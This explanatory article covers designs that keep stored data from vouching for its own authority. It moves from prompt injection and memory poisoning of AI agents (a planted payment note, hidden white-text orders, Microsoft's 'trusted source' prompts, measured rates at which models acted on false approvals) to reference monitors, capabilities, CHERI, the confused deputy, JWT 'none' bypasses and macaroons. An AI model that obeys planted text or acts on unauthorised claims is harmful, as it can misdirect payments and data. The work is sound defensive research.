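# Security designs that prevent data from vouching for its own authority

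## What does it mean for data to vouch for its own authority?

Stored text often includes claims about how far to trust it. A file may be labeled "official", a message may open with "approved by management", and a software tool's description may say that the tool is safe. A security design prevents data from vouching for its own authority when no such claim can expand what the item is allowed to cause. The system sets those limits using records and policies that the item's author cannot write. The idea is decades older than language models, but it matters more now because companies give these models tools that move money and send email, and memory that persists between sessions.

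Suppose a company handles its invoices with an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses what to do next. The agent's stored notes include the line "Finance has approved payments to account 4471". Weeks after that note was saved, an employee asks the agent to pay a supplier. The agent searches its notes, finds this one and prepares a transfer to account 4471.

Whether the transfer should go through depends on three things that people easily confuse: what the note states, who wrote it, and what it is allowed to trigger. Even if Finance did approve the account, a stranger could have written the note, and a stranger's note should not release money. If the system knows that the writer was a Finance clerk logged in under her own name, she may still have mistyped the number, and clerks may have no power to approve new accounts. If company policy lets the note release payments because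 it came through a channel reserved for approvals, an intruder may still have stolen a password for that channel, and the account may belong to a swindler.

Security engineers have long distinguished authorship from permission. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) describes a guard that needs both the source of a request and the rule that governs it. Authentication answers "Who said this?", and authorization answers "Who is trusted to access this?" The paper calls the source a principal, meaning a person, program or organisation that can make requests and to whom the system can attribute them. Authority here means what a principal or an item may in fact cause, regardless of what anyone has written about it.

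Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, treat the truth of a claim as a separate question from its authority. In their example, an agent handles a $100 expense claim that nobody has really approved, and the payment tool requires signatures from two of three named principals. An attacker who controls two signers can produce an approval that is valid but false, while an attacker who controls only one cannot. They ran cases of this kind on Llama 4 Maverick, the only model that passed their entry checks for the experiment. The false claim always went through when the attacker controlled enough signers and never did otherwise.

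### How a stored note turns into an action

A language model takes in a sequence of short pieces of text, called tokens, and predicts the next one. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) explains that a typical agent combines the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and any documents it has fetched into one such sequence. Markers show who supplied each part, but the markers are tokens too, so anyone who can get text into the sequence can imitate them. The model has no separate, unforgeable sign of where a sentence came from.

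The model cannot pay anybody itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the usual arrangement, in which the model outputs a tool call, a structured request containing the name of a tool and its arguments. Other code runs the operation and returns the result to the conversation, where the model uses it to determine its next step. Between the request and its execution, a system can run a check that does not depend on the model's judgement.

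Memory works through the same loop. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model calls the tool to create or edit files in a memory directory, the application stores them, and in a later session the model calls the tool again to read them. The service automatically adds a standing instruction for the model to check this directory before doing anything else. When the agent retrieves a note, the note enters the same sequence as the user's request, and the agent acts on it. Any information the agent had about the note's source when writing it is lost by then, unless some part of the system kept it.

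This arrangement makes prompt injection possible, in which someone places text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Bhattarai and Vu give the example of a researcher who asks an agent to summarise several papers, one of which contains an order, in white text on a white background, to read sensitive files and send them out. Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers fixed by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database engine can never mistake the input for a command. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 that language models may never get an equally complete fix, because they have no internal distinction between data and instructions and only predict the next token.

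The note about account 4471 is harder to detect than the hidden order in the paper because it contains no command. A filter that looks for suspicious instructions would find only an ordinary sentence about a past decision, like those common in legitimate notes. The harm would come from the agent treating that sentence as proof that the decision happened.

Businesses have already tried to plant notes like this. In 60 days of reviewing links in email traffic, Microsoft (2026) found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies, most of them behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking a button opened the reader's own assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asked for a summary of the page and told the assistant to remember the company as "a trusted source". When Microsoft tested this with an invented website, the assistant saved the site in its memories as a trusted source. The companies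 were ordinary firms looking for publicity, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce several of the earlier reported behaviours in its own assistant. These prompts are also a problem for systems that track sources, because the planted text arrives in the box where the user types. Such a system has to distinguish text the user typed from text a link filled in, or it will record the wrong source from the start.

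### The principle as a formula

The principle is that content may shape which action an agent proposes, and never whether the system permits it. It can be put more exactly. Let c be everything in the item that its author can write. Let r be the system's own record of the item: where it came from, and any approval that an entitled principal has entered for it or for the values in it. Let a be the action the agent proposes. Just before a consequential tool call runs, a check called the gate returns a verdict G(c, r, a), which is either "permit" or "refuse". The principle requires that

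G(c, r, a) = G(c′, r, a) for every c and c′.

If the record and the proposed action stay the same, no change to the note c can change the gate's verdict. The simplest way to build such a gate is to leave c out of its input.

Suppose the record for the 4471 note is "arrived in an email from outside the company; no approval on file". The gate refuses the transfer. If the sender had written "Finance and the chief executive have both approved account 4471, verified, urgent", only c would be different, and the gate would still refuse. If someone in Finance with the power to do so then adds account 4471 to the supplier register, this changes r but not the note, and the gate lets the payment through.

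Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, comes closest to stating this principle. In his model, each memory item has a content field and separate fields for its origin, scope, time of writing and the class of action it may support. A trusted monitor sets the origin according to the channel the item arrived on, never from its text. One step in his security proof covers an attacker who gets a note reworded until it looks harmless. Rewording changes only fields that play no part in the authority decision, so the decision on every stored item stays the same. Louck takes from older work on information flow the rule that an item's standing may be raised only by a trusted principal, "never by the untrusted data vouching for itself". Operating systems enforced similar separations long before. They used reference monitors, which check every access and cannot be altered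 by the programs they check, and capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that both name a resource and permit a use of it.

Strictly read, the formula also rules out a scanner that blocks a payment because the note looks malicious, since the decision would then depend on c. A designer can add such a scanner without losing the protection, provided it can only change "permit" to "refuse". An attacker could then use the note's wording to get a payment blocked, which is a nuisance, but not to get one approved.

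### What content may still do

The formula holds the action a fixed because content should influence which action the agent chooses. An agent that ignored its notes would be useless for paying suppliers. The gate allows for models that propose actions based on false claims, and Zhu and colleagues measured how often some models do this. Over 48 tasks, they gave four models approvals with invalid proofs. Nemotron 3 Super requested the protected action in 52.1% of trials and Llama 4 Maverick in 54.2%, against 0.8% for GPT-5.4 and none for Claude Sonnet 5. The gate carried out none of these requests, which was certain in advance because it rejects invalid proofs by a fixed rule. The differences between models are more informative. They show that without the gate, the payment system's safety would have depended almost entirely on which model the company had bought.

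The gate blocks only actions that the policy forbids. If accounts 4471 and 5520 are both on the supplier register, a false note can still lead the agent to send one supplier's money to the other, unless the policy also ties each account to a supplier and an invoice. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, similarly notes that restricting an agent's authority does not help when poisoned memory leads it to pick a permitted tool that is wrong for the situation.

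The case is harder when the user tells the agent to rely on the content. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) discusses a user who asks an agent to read a file and invite the person listed there. The user gives permission to invite, and the file supplies only the name. The formula can cover this case, because the gate can check the system's record that the name came from the file the user pointed to, without relying on any claim in the file about its own reliability. Designers disagree about what should happen if an outsider has tampered with the file. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* leaves such cases out of its evaluation, on the ground that the user chose to trust the file and the agent did as it was told. Louck's gate would refuse a payment whose account number came from an untrusted note until two independent trusted principals confirmed the number or the user approved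 that exact payment. Louck's rule seems better for payments, because an employee who says "pay the account in the note" has probably assumed that a colleague wrote it.

### Why a field named "trusted" is still content

Many memory systems store structured entries rather than bare sentences. The 4471 note might have a field "trusted" set to "true", or a field "approved_by" set to "Finance". Such fields look like a system record, but whether they are one depends entirely on who can write them. If the sender of the email can fill in the field, or if the agent fills it in after reading the email, the field belongs to c, and the gate must ignore it. Any such statement or field is called self-description. An "approved_by" column in a payment register that only Finance staff can edit belongs to r, but a copy of that column in the agent's notes belongs to c, since the agent could have written anything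 there.

A single memory entry can contain both records and unverified claims. *MemLineage* (2026) describes memory entries that carry a text, a creation time and whatever metadata "the host or agent attaches", where the host is the ordinary program that runs the model. Metadata that the host attaches from its own knowledge of the channel can serve as a record, but the agent's metadata may repeat something the agent has just read.

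*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) turns this into a rule about tools. Every variable that opens a gate must be a trusted fact, and no tool that copies or summarises outside content may set one. A tool that reads web pages can therefore add an account number to what the agent knows, but it cannot set "payment confirmed". Only a step such as explicit confirmation by the user can do that. The system in *SAFE-Mem* (2026) makes the separation visible by printing each entry's level of authority in a marker around the entry, outside its text.

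Models react unpredictably to such labels when they have to judge them themselves. In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave three models the same claims under different labels. Nemotron chose the protected action for half of the false claims when they were unsigned, for none when they came with a verified source identity, and for 83.3% when they came with metadata in the same format that conferred no authority. With that metadata, the rate was the same for true claims. Llama chose the protected action for 98.3% of the false unsigned claims, so a label could hardly raise its rate.

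### False claims and honest ones

The 4471 note could also come from an honest colleague in sales who has heard that Finance approved the account, and she may even be right. The gate still has to treat her note exactly as it treats the thief's, because she has no power to approve accounts, and her belief that somebody else approved this one is not an approval. If the gate instead tried to tell honest notes from false ones by their wording, the thief would copy the wording.

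Harm can also occur without an attacker. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) describes a buyer who may order lunches from a caterer for up to $6,000. A purchasing database, which has no say over permissions, lists the same caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The agent merges the two when it updates its memory, and later places a $6,000 order for refreshments that nobody authorised. Both sources were accurate, yet the result was authority laundering, the process by which an item comes to be treated as having authority that its source never held.

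The drawback of equal treatment is that the gate blocks the payment even though the saleswoman's note is true and the supplier is waiting. Her note can still prompt the agent to ask Finance about account 4471, and the payment goes out once someone there enters the approval.

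## How did operating systems keep permissions out of the reach of data?

A gate that checks a record instead of trusting a note is only as reliable as that record. If the sender of the email about account 4471 could also edit the supplier register, the gate would stop nothing. Designers of shared computers faced this problem in the 1960s, when different people's programs began to run side by side on one machine and any of them might try to change the records that kept them apart.

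Lampson's *Protection* (1971) gives the simplest answer, an imaginary system whose programs share nothing and can only send each other messages. The system puts the sender's number at the front of every message. If program 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9, the receiver gets 6389, 31, 45, 9. The sender cannot change the first number. It can put another program's number later in the message, but the receiver checks only the position that the system fills. The number does not need to be secret, because knowing it does not help another program pose as program 6389.

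### One table, two ways to store it

Sharing takes a lot of work in such a system because every program needs its own list of friends and its own code to check that list. Lampson therefore added a table, the access matrix. Each row stands for a subject (a user or a running program), and each column stands for an object that needs protection, such as a file. Each cell lists the kinds of access the subject has to the object. The following example comes from *Capability- and Object-Based System Concepts*, the opening chapter of Levy's 1984 book on capability machines.

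| | File1 | File2 | Mailbox10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fred | read, write | none | send |
| Sandy | read | read | send, receive |

Such a table can protect files only if there are rules about who may change it. In Lampson's version, a subject with "owner" access to an object can add any entry to that object's column. A subject can pass on an access it holds only if the entry has a copy flag. A subject with "control" over another can remove the other's entries. Only subjects that the table already authorizes can therefore change it, and the contents of the files have no effect. Even if File2 contained only the sentence "Fred may read this", Fred's cell would still be empty. Lampson left open whether an owner should also be able to take access away.

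Most cells in a real table would be empty, so systems store the table by column or by row. A column stored with its object is an access control list, which names the subjects who may use that object. A row stored with its subject is a list of capabilities, each of which names an object and the permitted uses. *Capability- and Object-Based System Concepts* compares the two to ways of controlling access to a bank's safe deposit boxes. The bank can keep a list of people for each box, but then it has to check everyone's identity and make sure that the night watchman cannot add a name. Or it can hand out keys without needing to check identities, but the keys must be very hard to forge.

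Many systems use both access lists and capabilities. When a program opens a file, the system checks the access list once and gives the program a capability, which the program uses for all later reading and writing.

### The component that checks

Some component has to check the table each time a program tries to access an object. In 1972 a panel working for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, described the requirements for that component. The panel was concerned about a "malicious user", someone with a legitimate account who writes programs to get around its restrictions. The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), requires the system to limit each program to the data "authorized (by an external authority)" for the person running it. The words in brackets rule out a program or file that supplies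 its own authorisation.

The panel called the idea the reference monitor. Anderson says any mechanism that implements it must be tamper-proof, must always run, and must be small enough to analyse and test completely.

If a program can alter the monitor or its records, the monitor's checks are useless. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) gives the example of the Burroughs 6700, which used descriptors, words in memory that define what a program may access. Users' programs could reach some of these descriptors, so it was very hard to be sure that a malicious programmer had not changed them.

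Programs exempted from the check become part of the security machinery, so they too must be tamperproof and small. If the machinery as a whole is too large to analyse, nobody can know whether it works in every case.

Anderson found all three failures in a system of the day, the HIS 635 computer running GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement suspended, so the check did not always run. Even if GCOS III itself counted as the monitor, it and its supporting software had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. It was also open to tampering, since several teams of testers had already broken in. Anderson thought that similar criticism applied to every other system on the market.

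Those break-ins are good evidence because they succeeded. Anderson points out that if the testers had failed, the system's security would still have been unknown. The third requirement exists because only a complete analysis can show that a monitor works, and people can completely analyse only something small.

The monitor also depends on three conditions outside it: the system has correctly identified its users, nobody can steal the disks, and the hardware works.

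### Keeping capabilities apart from data

A monitor that works from access lists can keep them in its own memory. Capabilities are harder to protect because programs hold them and pass them around, and a program that could write its own could gain access to anything. *Early Capability Architectures*, another chapter of Levy's book, traces the word to a 1966 design by Dennis and Van Horn of MIT. In that design, the operating system maintains a list of capabilities for each process, or running program. The process refers to a capability by its position in the list, so if it makes up a number, it can at most select another capability it already holds. A process can start a subordinate one, which begins with an empty list and can receive only copies of capabilities its parent holds.

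Early builders protected such lists by storing them apart from data. A PDP-1 time-sharing system at MIT kept each list in a fixed block of memory that programs could not read or change. Designers at the University of Chicago went further with the Magic Number Machine, begun in 1967 but never completed. It had separate registers and separate memory for data and capabilities. A program could copy a capability but could not do arithmetic on it or overwrite part of it. The designers never gave users data access to capability memory, because they could have used it to forge capabilities.

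The alternative was to store capabilities and data side by side and mark the difference in hardware. IBM's System/38, released in 1978, had an extra tag bit for each 32-bit word of memory. *Issues in Capability-Based Architectures* explains that only the machine's microcode, its lowest layer of built-in instructions, could reach these bits. A capability filled four words, and all four tags had to be on. With that check alone, a program could have pointed at the second half of one capability and the first half of the next, and presented those four tagged words as a capability that nobody had issued. IBM prevented this by accepting capabilities only at addresses divisible by 16.

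Separate lists needed no extra hardware for each word of memory, and the system could search them quickly. Tags let programmers keep a capability next to the data it belonged with, where they usually want it. The computer scientist Fabry predicted in 1974 that tags would prevail in the long run, but ten years later lists were still more common.

### Tagged memory today

Tags have since come back with CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions), an extension to the instruction sets of ordinary processors. It replaces pointers, the numbers programs use to refer to places in memory, with capabilities. According to *FRESCO* (2026), each capability on a 64-bit machine takes up 128 bits, plus a validity tag that the hardware stores elsewhere. The 128 bits contain an address, the bounds of the memory the program may reach from it, and the permitted uses. The processor checks the tag,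 bounds and permissions before every access. A program can narrow a capability, for instance to share only part of a block of memory, but *PoisonCap* (2026) notes that it can never widen the narrowed capability again.

An attacker who wants a capability for memory that holds someone's password can work out its 128 bits and write them to memory with ordinary instructions. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) explains that these writes cannot set the tag that marks a capability as valid, and that they clear the tag if they overwrite a valid capability. Programs can still read the 128 bits as plain numbers, but the processor will not use them to reach memory, even if they exactly match a valid capability.

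The permissions in this design are stored with the pointer, in bits that the program can see and overwrite. The principle evidently allows permissions to sit close to data, as long as the person who writes the data cannot also write the mark that makes the permission valid.

CHERI is still being brought into ordinary products. *μFork* (2025) lists CHERI hardware from three companies: a development board from Arm, devices from SCI and a processor core from Codasip. SCI's devices follow CHERIoT (2025), a version of CHERI for small processors. CHERIoT reached release 1.0 in November 2025, while SCI was waiting for its first chips from the factory. The CHERI standard for the open RISC-V instruction set was still a draft in May 2026, when LLVM's *[RISC-V][MC] Introduce initial support for RVY (CHERI)* (2026) added the first support for it to those widely used compiler tools.

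A tag does not indicate whether the data behind a pointer is trustworthy, a question that integrity models address. It also does not stop a program from using a valid capability for the wrong purpose.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The classic case of a valid permission used for the wrong purpose happened on a system without capabilities. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Tymshare kept a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output.

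The compiler also collected statistics about how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file in SYSX called STAT. To allow this, Tymshare's staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory. That directory also contained BILL, which held the billing information.

A user found out about BILL and typed (SYSX)BILL as the name of the debugging output file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system in a request to open the file for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's licence, which covered everything in SYSX, and opened the file. The debugging output replaced the billing information.

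The operating system had identified the compiler correctly, and the compiler did have permission to write in SYSX, so a more careful identity check would not have helped. The compiler wrote statistics on Tymshare's authority and debugging output on the user's, but it had no way to tell the operating system which authority it meant to use. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy. Anderson had noticed the same weakness in 1972. In most systems, a service routine could not determine who had called it, so it could not judge whether the request was proper.

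The operating system followed the gate's formula in this case. The user's text contained only a file name, with no claim to authority, and the system used its own records to decide. Tymshare still lost its billing information, because those records listed what the compiler was allowed to do but not who had chosen the file.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output to other directories, but users had good reasons to want that. It could refuse file names in SYSX, but the directory did not yet have that name when the programmers wrote the code, and some users were allowed to write there. It could refuse only BILL, but SYSX contained other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code was correct until the compiler received its licence. Meanwhile, the operating system's rule for opening files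 had grown to contain fourteen "ands" and "ors".

Tymshare then added a system call for "switching hats", which let the compiler declare whose authority it was using. This would have protected the billing data. But some programs soon proved to need more than two hats, and the scheme did not extend easily to permissions for things other than files.

In a capability system, the compiler would hold a capability for STAT and use it to write the statistics. A user who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would use that capability to write to it. The user had no capability for BILL, so he could not have given the compiler one. Typing the file's name would not have worked either, because the compiler would no longer use its own permissions to open files that users named.

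Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished*, use the term ambient authority for permissions that a program exercises without selecting them. They compare it to a world of doors without keys, where each door opens for the right people. The compiler's licence was ambient authority in this sense. Removing ambient authority is not enough to solve the problem, because a program that holds a ring of keys and tries each one on whatever door the user points to will still open the wrong door. The user must also be unable to point to a door without handing over its key. Even then, a badly written program can mix up two capabilities it legitimately holds.

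### Permission bits and the removable disk

Unix file permissions prevent data from vouching for its own authority on a single machine, but not once the disk moves to another. Unix and its relatives, such as Linux, store each file's owner and permission bits in a small record separate from the file's contents. A file that contains the words "everyone may run this as administrator" gets no extra permissions from them. Only the owner or the administrator can change the bits, using a system call separate from the one that writes to the file.

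One of these bits, called set-user-ID, makes a program run with the authority of the file's owner rather than that of the person who starts it. The command for changing a password needs it because ordinary users cannot write to the password file. Such programs are deputies, like the compiler, and a carelessly written one can be confused in the same way. Linux also clears the set-user-ID bit when an ordinary user's program writes to the file, so that the new contents do not inherit a permission given to the old ones. This precaution resembles CHERI's tags.

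Unix also offers a partial remedy for Hardy's problem. If a user directs a command's output to a file, the shell, the program that reads typed commands, opens the file with the user's authority. It then passes the command a file descriptor, a number that refers to an entry in a table the operating system keeps. Miller and colleagues consider file descriptors nearly equivalent to capabilities. If Tymshare's compiler had received its debugging file this way, the attempt to open BILL would have failed before the compiler started.

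A USB stick also stores the permission bits for its files. A student who is the administrator of her own laptop can copy a shell onto the stick, make the administrator the file's owner and turn on set-user-ID. If she then plugs the stick into a university computer where she has an ordinary account, and that computer accepts the bits, she can run the shell and take full control of the machine.

The student was entitled to set those bits on her own laptop, but her decisions carry no authority on the university's computer. There, everything on the stick is content that a stranger wrote, including the parts that look like the system's own records. The usual defence is to mount the disk (attach its files to the system) with the "nosuid" option. The computer then ignores the set-user-ID bits on that disk, and the shell runs with the student's ordinary permissions. Linux applies this option by default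 when an administrator allows ordinary users to mount a disk themselves. The option also removes the special authority of legitimate set-user-ID programs on the disk.

Capabilities have the same problem when they are moved to another system. The System/38 wrote its tags to disk with the data and restored them on reading, which is safe only if nobody can edit the disk on another machine. *Issues in Capability-Based Architectures* mentions the integrity of capabilities on transportable media and networks as an additional concern but offers no solution. A receiving system can refuse to honour permissions from outside, as the "nosuid" mount option does, or require cryptographic evidence of who issued them.

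### Three objections to capabilities

Most systems still rely on access lists, even though capabilities can prevent confused deputies. Miller and colleagues reply to three objections that they believe have discouraged people from using capabilities, though some of their replies are stronger than others.

Access lists and capabilities differ in how a program refers to a file, and that difference alone makes the choice between them matter. Some people argue that it doesn't, since both store the same matrix of permissions, but that is true only of a snapshot. In an access-list system, a program must refer to a file by something other than its permission, usually a name, and the system then looks up whether the program may use it. This separation allowed a user to supply the name of BILL and the compiler to supply the authority. A capability can both identify a file and carry the permission to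 use it. Miller and colleagues add that access lists usually grant permissions to whole user accounts, whereas capability systems can give each running program its own. They acknowledge that this second difference is one of practice, since an access list could name individual programs.

The confinement objection is that capabilities spread uncontrollably, because anyone who has one can pass it on. Boebert argued this in 1984 with a military example. Alice works at a low level of secrecy and Bob at a high one. Bob may read low-level storage but must not write to it, because he could leak secrets. Alice may write to it, and she stores her write capability there. Bob reads the capability and can then use it to write secrets where Alice will find them.

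The attack works only if capabilities can go wherever data can. Nearly all capability systems treat reading data and reading capabilities as different operations, so they can let Bob read data without letting him read capabilities. Miller and colleagues also cite a formal proof that a system with separate controls on the two can enforce confinement. In most such systems, Alice also cannot give Bob anything unless she already holds a capability to communicate with him. The objection holds against systems like Amoeba, in which a capability is just a string of bits that anyone can copy. It also holds for the keys in the bank, which a friend can lend to anyone, and Miller and colleagues suspect that this comparison has misled many people.

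Revocation is the most serious of the three. Once Bob has a capability, nobody else can take it out of his list. So instead of giving Bob a capability for a third object, Carol, Alice gives him one for a forwarder, a small program that passes his messages on to Carol. Alice keeps a switch that turns the forwarder off. When she uses it, Bob still has his capability, but he can no longer reach Carol through it, and neither can anyone he has passed it to. Redell described this method in 1974.

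The method works, but Alice has to set it up before she hands anything over, and each message has to pass through the forwarder. Of the early machines in Levy's book, only the System/38 supported revocation. It did so by checking some capabilities against a list of permissions for each user, which brought back part of what capabilities had replaced. CHERI pointers lead straight to memory, without a forwarder. To revoke one, according to *PICASSO* (2026), the system has to search memory and registers exhaustively for every copy and clear its tag. Revocation is therefore possible, despite the objection, but it takes extra work.

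Another advantage of access lists is that they make it easy to find out who can use a given object. An auditor can see who may add accounts to the supplier register by reading the register's list. *Issues in Capability-Based Architectures* concedes that it is difficult to find out who can use a given object in most capability systems.

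## Can data carry proof of its own authority?

A computer can ignore the permission bits on a stranger's disk, but a company has to consider some permissions that come from outside. It may receive a signed contract, a login token from a browser, or a program with a mathematical proof that it is safe to run. Each of these proves something only to a recipient who already holds something from another source, such as a key, a secret or a policy, even though it seems to carry its own authority.

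### "Says" and "controls"

*A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1993) develops a logic that shows what a recipient needs in order to accept a statement. "A says s" means that the principal A has made the statement s, which can be a fact ("this is Carol's public key") or a command ("delete the file"). "A controls s" is short for "if A says s, then s", and it expresses trust in A about s. An access control list for s contains one such entry for each principal trusted on s. A recipient can infer s from "A says s" and "A controls s" together.

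Let s be the statement "the company may pay account 4471", and suppose the note about that account arrives with a digital signature. The signer makes the signature with a private key that only she holds, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. In the table below, "K speaks for A" means that anything signed with key K counts as a statement by A.

| Step | Statement | Source |
|---|---|---|
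| 1 | Key K1 speaks for the company's key registrar | the payment system's own records |
| 2 | K1 says that key K2 speaks for Finance | a certificate sent with the note |
| 3 | The registrar controls which key speaks for Finance | the payment system's own records |
| 4 | K2 speaks for Finance | steps 1, 2 and 3 |
| 5 | K2 says s | the signature on the note |
| 6 | Finance says s | steps 4 and 5 |
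| 7 | Finance controls s | the payment system's own records |
| 8 | s | steps 6 and 7 |

The sender can supply only steps 2 and 5. If the payment system did not hold step 1, a thief could create two pairs of keys, call one the registrar's and use it to certify the other as Finance's. Without step 7, the system could verify that Finance had approved the account but not whether Finance's approval counts.

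The sender might try to supply step 7 as well, by adding "and I am entitled to approve this account". Under the axioms of the logic, this adds nothing. If s is true, then "if A says s, then s" is also true, because its second half is true. The axioms also imply that a principal who says something says everything that follows from it, so anyone who says s has already said "I control s".

The payment system cannot prove that claim from the thief's statements. Suppose the thief says s while company policy forbids the payment, so s is false. By saying s, he has also said that he controls s. But "the thief controls s" means "if the thief says s, then s", which is false here because he says s and s is false. All the axioms hold in this situation, so no deduction from his statements can establish that he controls s, and that trust has to come from somewhere else.

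Designers can remove this protection by accident. Abadi and colleagues considered an axiom that would let every principal decide who else may speak for it. They rejected it as a general rule because some principals are groups, and the axiom would have let any member of a group such as Finance add new members.

The note about account 4471 is weaker evidence than the table implies. It reads "Finance has approved payments", but if a colleague in sales signed it, the system has only "Sales says that Finance says payments are approved", which Abadi and colleagues call Sales quoting Finance. Naming Finance in the note is not enough for the payment system to act on it. The system's access list must have an entry for Sales quoting Finance, or Finance must sign a certificate that makes Sales its delegate and the list must have an entry for Sales acting on Finance's behalf.

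### Login tokens and the algorithm "none"

The table also assumes that the system checks signatures properly. For years, some software let the sender decide how to do that.

JSON Web Tokens are small signed records that many web services use for logins and permissions. A server might issue a token with the claim "logged in as admin", and the user's browser then sends that token with later requests. Each token has a header, a payload that contains the claims, and a signature. A header field called "alg" names the algorithm that produced the signature.

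Tim McLean pointed out on chosenplaintext.ca (2015) that a library had to read a token's "alg" field before it had verified anything, so whoever wrote the token could choose how the library would verify it. One option was "none", which the standard offered for tokens whose integrity the system had already verified in another way. An attacker could write any claims, set "alg" to "none" and leave the signature empty, and some libraries would report a valid signature.

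Most libraries soon refused "none" whenever the server had supplied a key, but this did not stop McLean's second attack. Some servers sign tokens with RSA, which uses a private key for signing and a public key for checking. Others use HMAC, which computes a short authentication code from the message and a secret key, and checks the code with the same key. A server that expects RSA gives the library its public key. If the attacker has set "alg" to HMAC, the library uses that public key as the HMAC secret. Because the key is public, the attacker can use it to compute a code that the library accepts.

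McLean's remedy was for the server to specify the algorithm each time it calls the library to verify a token. A server that needs several algorithms can keep a separate key for each, and look up the key and its algorithm together in its own records. The header can still contain "alg", but the library should at most check that it matches the algorithm the server specified.

*JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, 2026), a draft of new guidance for the internet's standards body, requires the recipient to determine which algorithms it permits for each issuer, and requires each key to work with exactly one algorithm. It also recommends lists of allowed algorithms over lists of forbidden ones. Some programs had banned only the exact spelling "none" but ignored capitalization when they read the header, so attackers got through with "noNE".

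The flaw keeps recurring. In *JOSE*, a draft that would deprecate "none", Madden (2026) counts 17 public reports of software that wrongly accepted it. GitLab's *jose-swift has JWT Signature Verification Bypass via None Algorithm* (2026) describes a library that returned "true" for every token that used "none", without any check. The US National Vulnerability Database lists the same mistake in recent versions of Authlib, a Python library, under *CVE-2026-28802*.

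Authlib also had a flaw that amounted to skipping step 1. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27962*, if the calling program supplied no key, the library took one from the token's own header. An attacker could therefore sign a token with their own private key and put the matching public key in the header. The signature would be mathematically correct, but it would show only that somebody had signed the token.

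Even a server with the right list can apply it to the wrong thing. NVD's *CVE-2026-48523* describes a flaw in PyJWT, another Python library, which checked the algorithm named in the header against the server's list but then verified the signature with whatever algorithm belonged to the key. The list was meant to take the decision away from the sender, but PyJWT applied it only to the sender's own description. An attacker could sign with a forbidden algorithm and name a permitted one in the header, though this is harder than the other attacks because it requires a registered key.

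### Permissions that holders can only narrow

Many web tokens work for anyone who has them, like the bank keys in the comparison with capabilities. They also tend to grant more access than needed. Hacking Distributed (2014) gives the example of a start-up that asks only for a user's address book but receives a token for all the user's data.

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, designed a token whose holder can add restrictions before passing it on. In their example, a storage service keeps data in numbered chunks. The service has a secret root key K. It picks a random identifier and computes a message authentication code for it:

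T0 = HMAC(K, identifier)

The identifier and T0 together form a macaroon that gives access to every chunk. Its holder wants to share only chunks 100 to 500, so she uses T0 as the key for a new code:

T1 = HMAC(T0, "chunk ∈ {100..500}")

She passes on the identifier, the text of the restriction and T1, but keeps T0 to herself. The recipient can do the same in turn, to give someone else read-only access:

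T2 = HMAC(T1, "operation == read")

The third person receives the identifier, both restrictions and T2. When he asks to read chunk 235, he sends all of these to the service. The service uses the identifier to find K, recomputes T0, T1 and T2, and compares its T2 with the one he sent. *Macaroons Escalated Quickly*, a blog post from the hosting company Fly.io, implements this recomputation in nine lines of Python. The service then checks the request against both restrictions. Reading chunk 235 passes, but writing to it would break the second restriction, and reading chunk 600 would break the first.

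Suppose the third person wants to write. If he deletes "operation == read", the service's computation ends at T1, so he has to send T1, which he never received. He cannot compute T1 from T2, because HMAC is designed so that nobody can recover the key from the code. Changing "read" to "write" also fails, because he would need T1 to compute the new code. He can use T2 to add a third restriction, such as "chunk ∈ {1..1000}", but every restriction has to hold, so he still gets only chunks 100 to 500.

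A macaroon therefore lets people the service does not trust set part of the access rule. This is safe because text from a holder can turn a "permit" into a "refuse" but never the reverse, just as a payment gate can safely use a scanner that only blocks payments. The protection depends on each person keeping the earlier code private. If the second person also sends T1 to the third, the third can write.

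Holders can narrow a macaroon's permissions without contacting the service. In another of Birgisson and colleagues' examples, an online forum holds a macaroon for reading and writing chunks 100 to 500. It gives one user a version that covers only chunk 235, expires earlier and works from only one network address. A restriction can also require evidence from a third party, such as proof that the user is logged in elsewhere and belongs to a certain group.

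Before an agent starts work, Finance could give it a macaroon with the restrictions "payee is account 5520" and "amount at most $2,000". If the agent then reads the false note and tries to pay account 4471, the payment service refuses.

To verify a macaroon, the service needs the root key, a record of what the identifier grants and code that can evaluate the restrictions. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge that only the service itself can verify its macaroons, and they outline a public-key version that removes this drawback. Macaroons handle revocation, the weak point of older capability systems, fairly well. They take so little computation to create that they can expire within seconds, and a restriction can require fresh evidence that nobody has withdrawn the permission.

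### Programs that carry proofs

Signatures and macaroons rely on someone holding a key. Proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee introduced in 1996, lets a computer safely run a program without using a key or knowing who wrote it.

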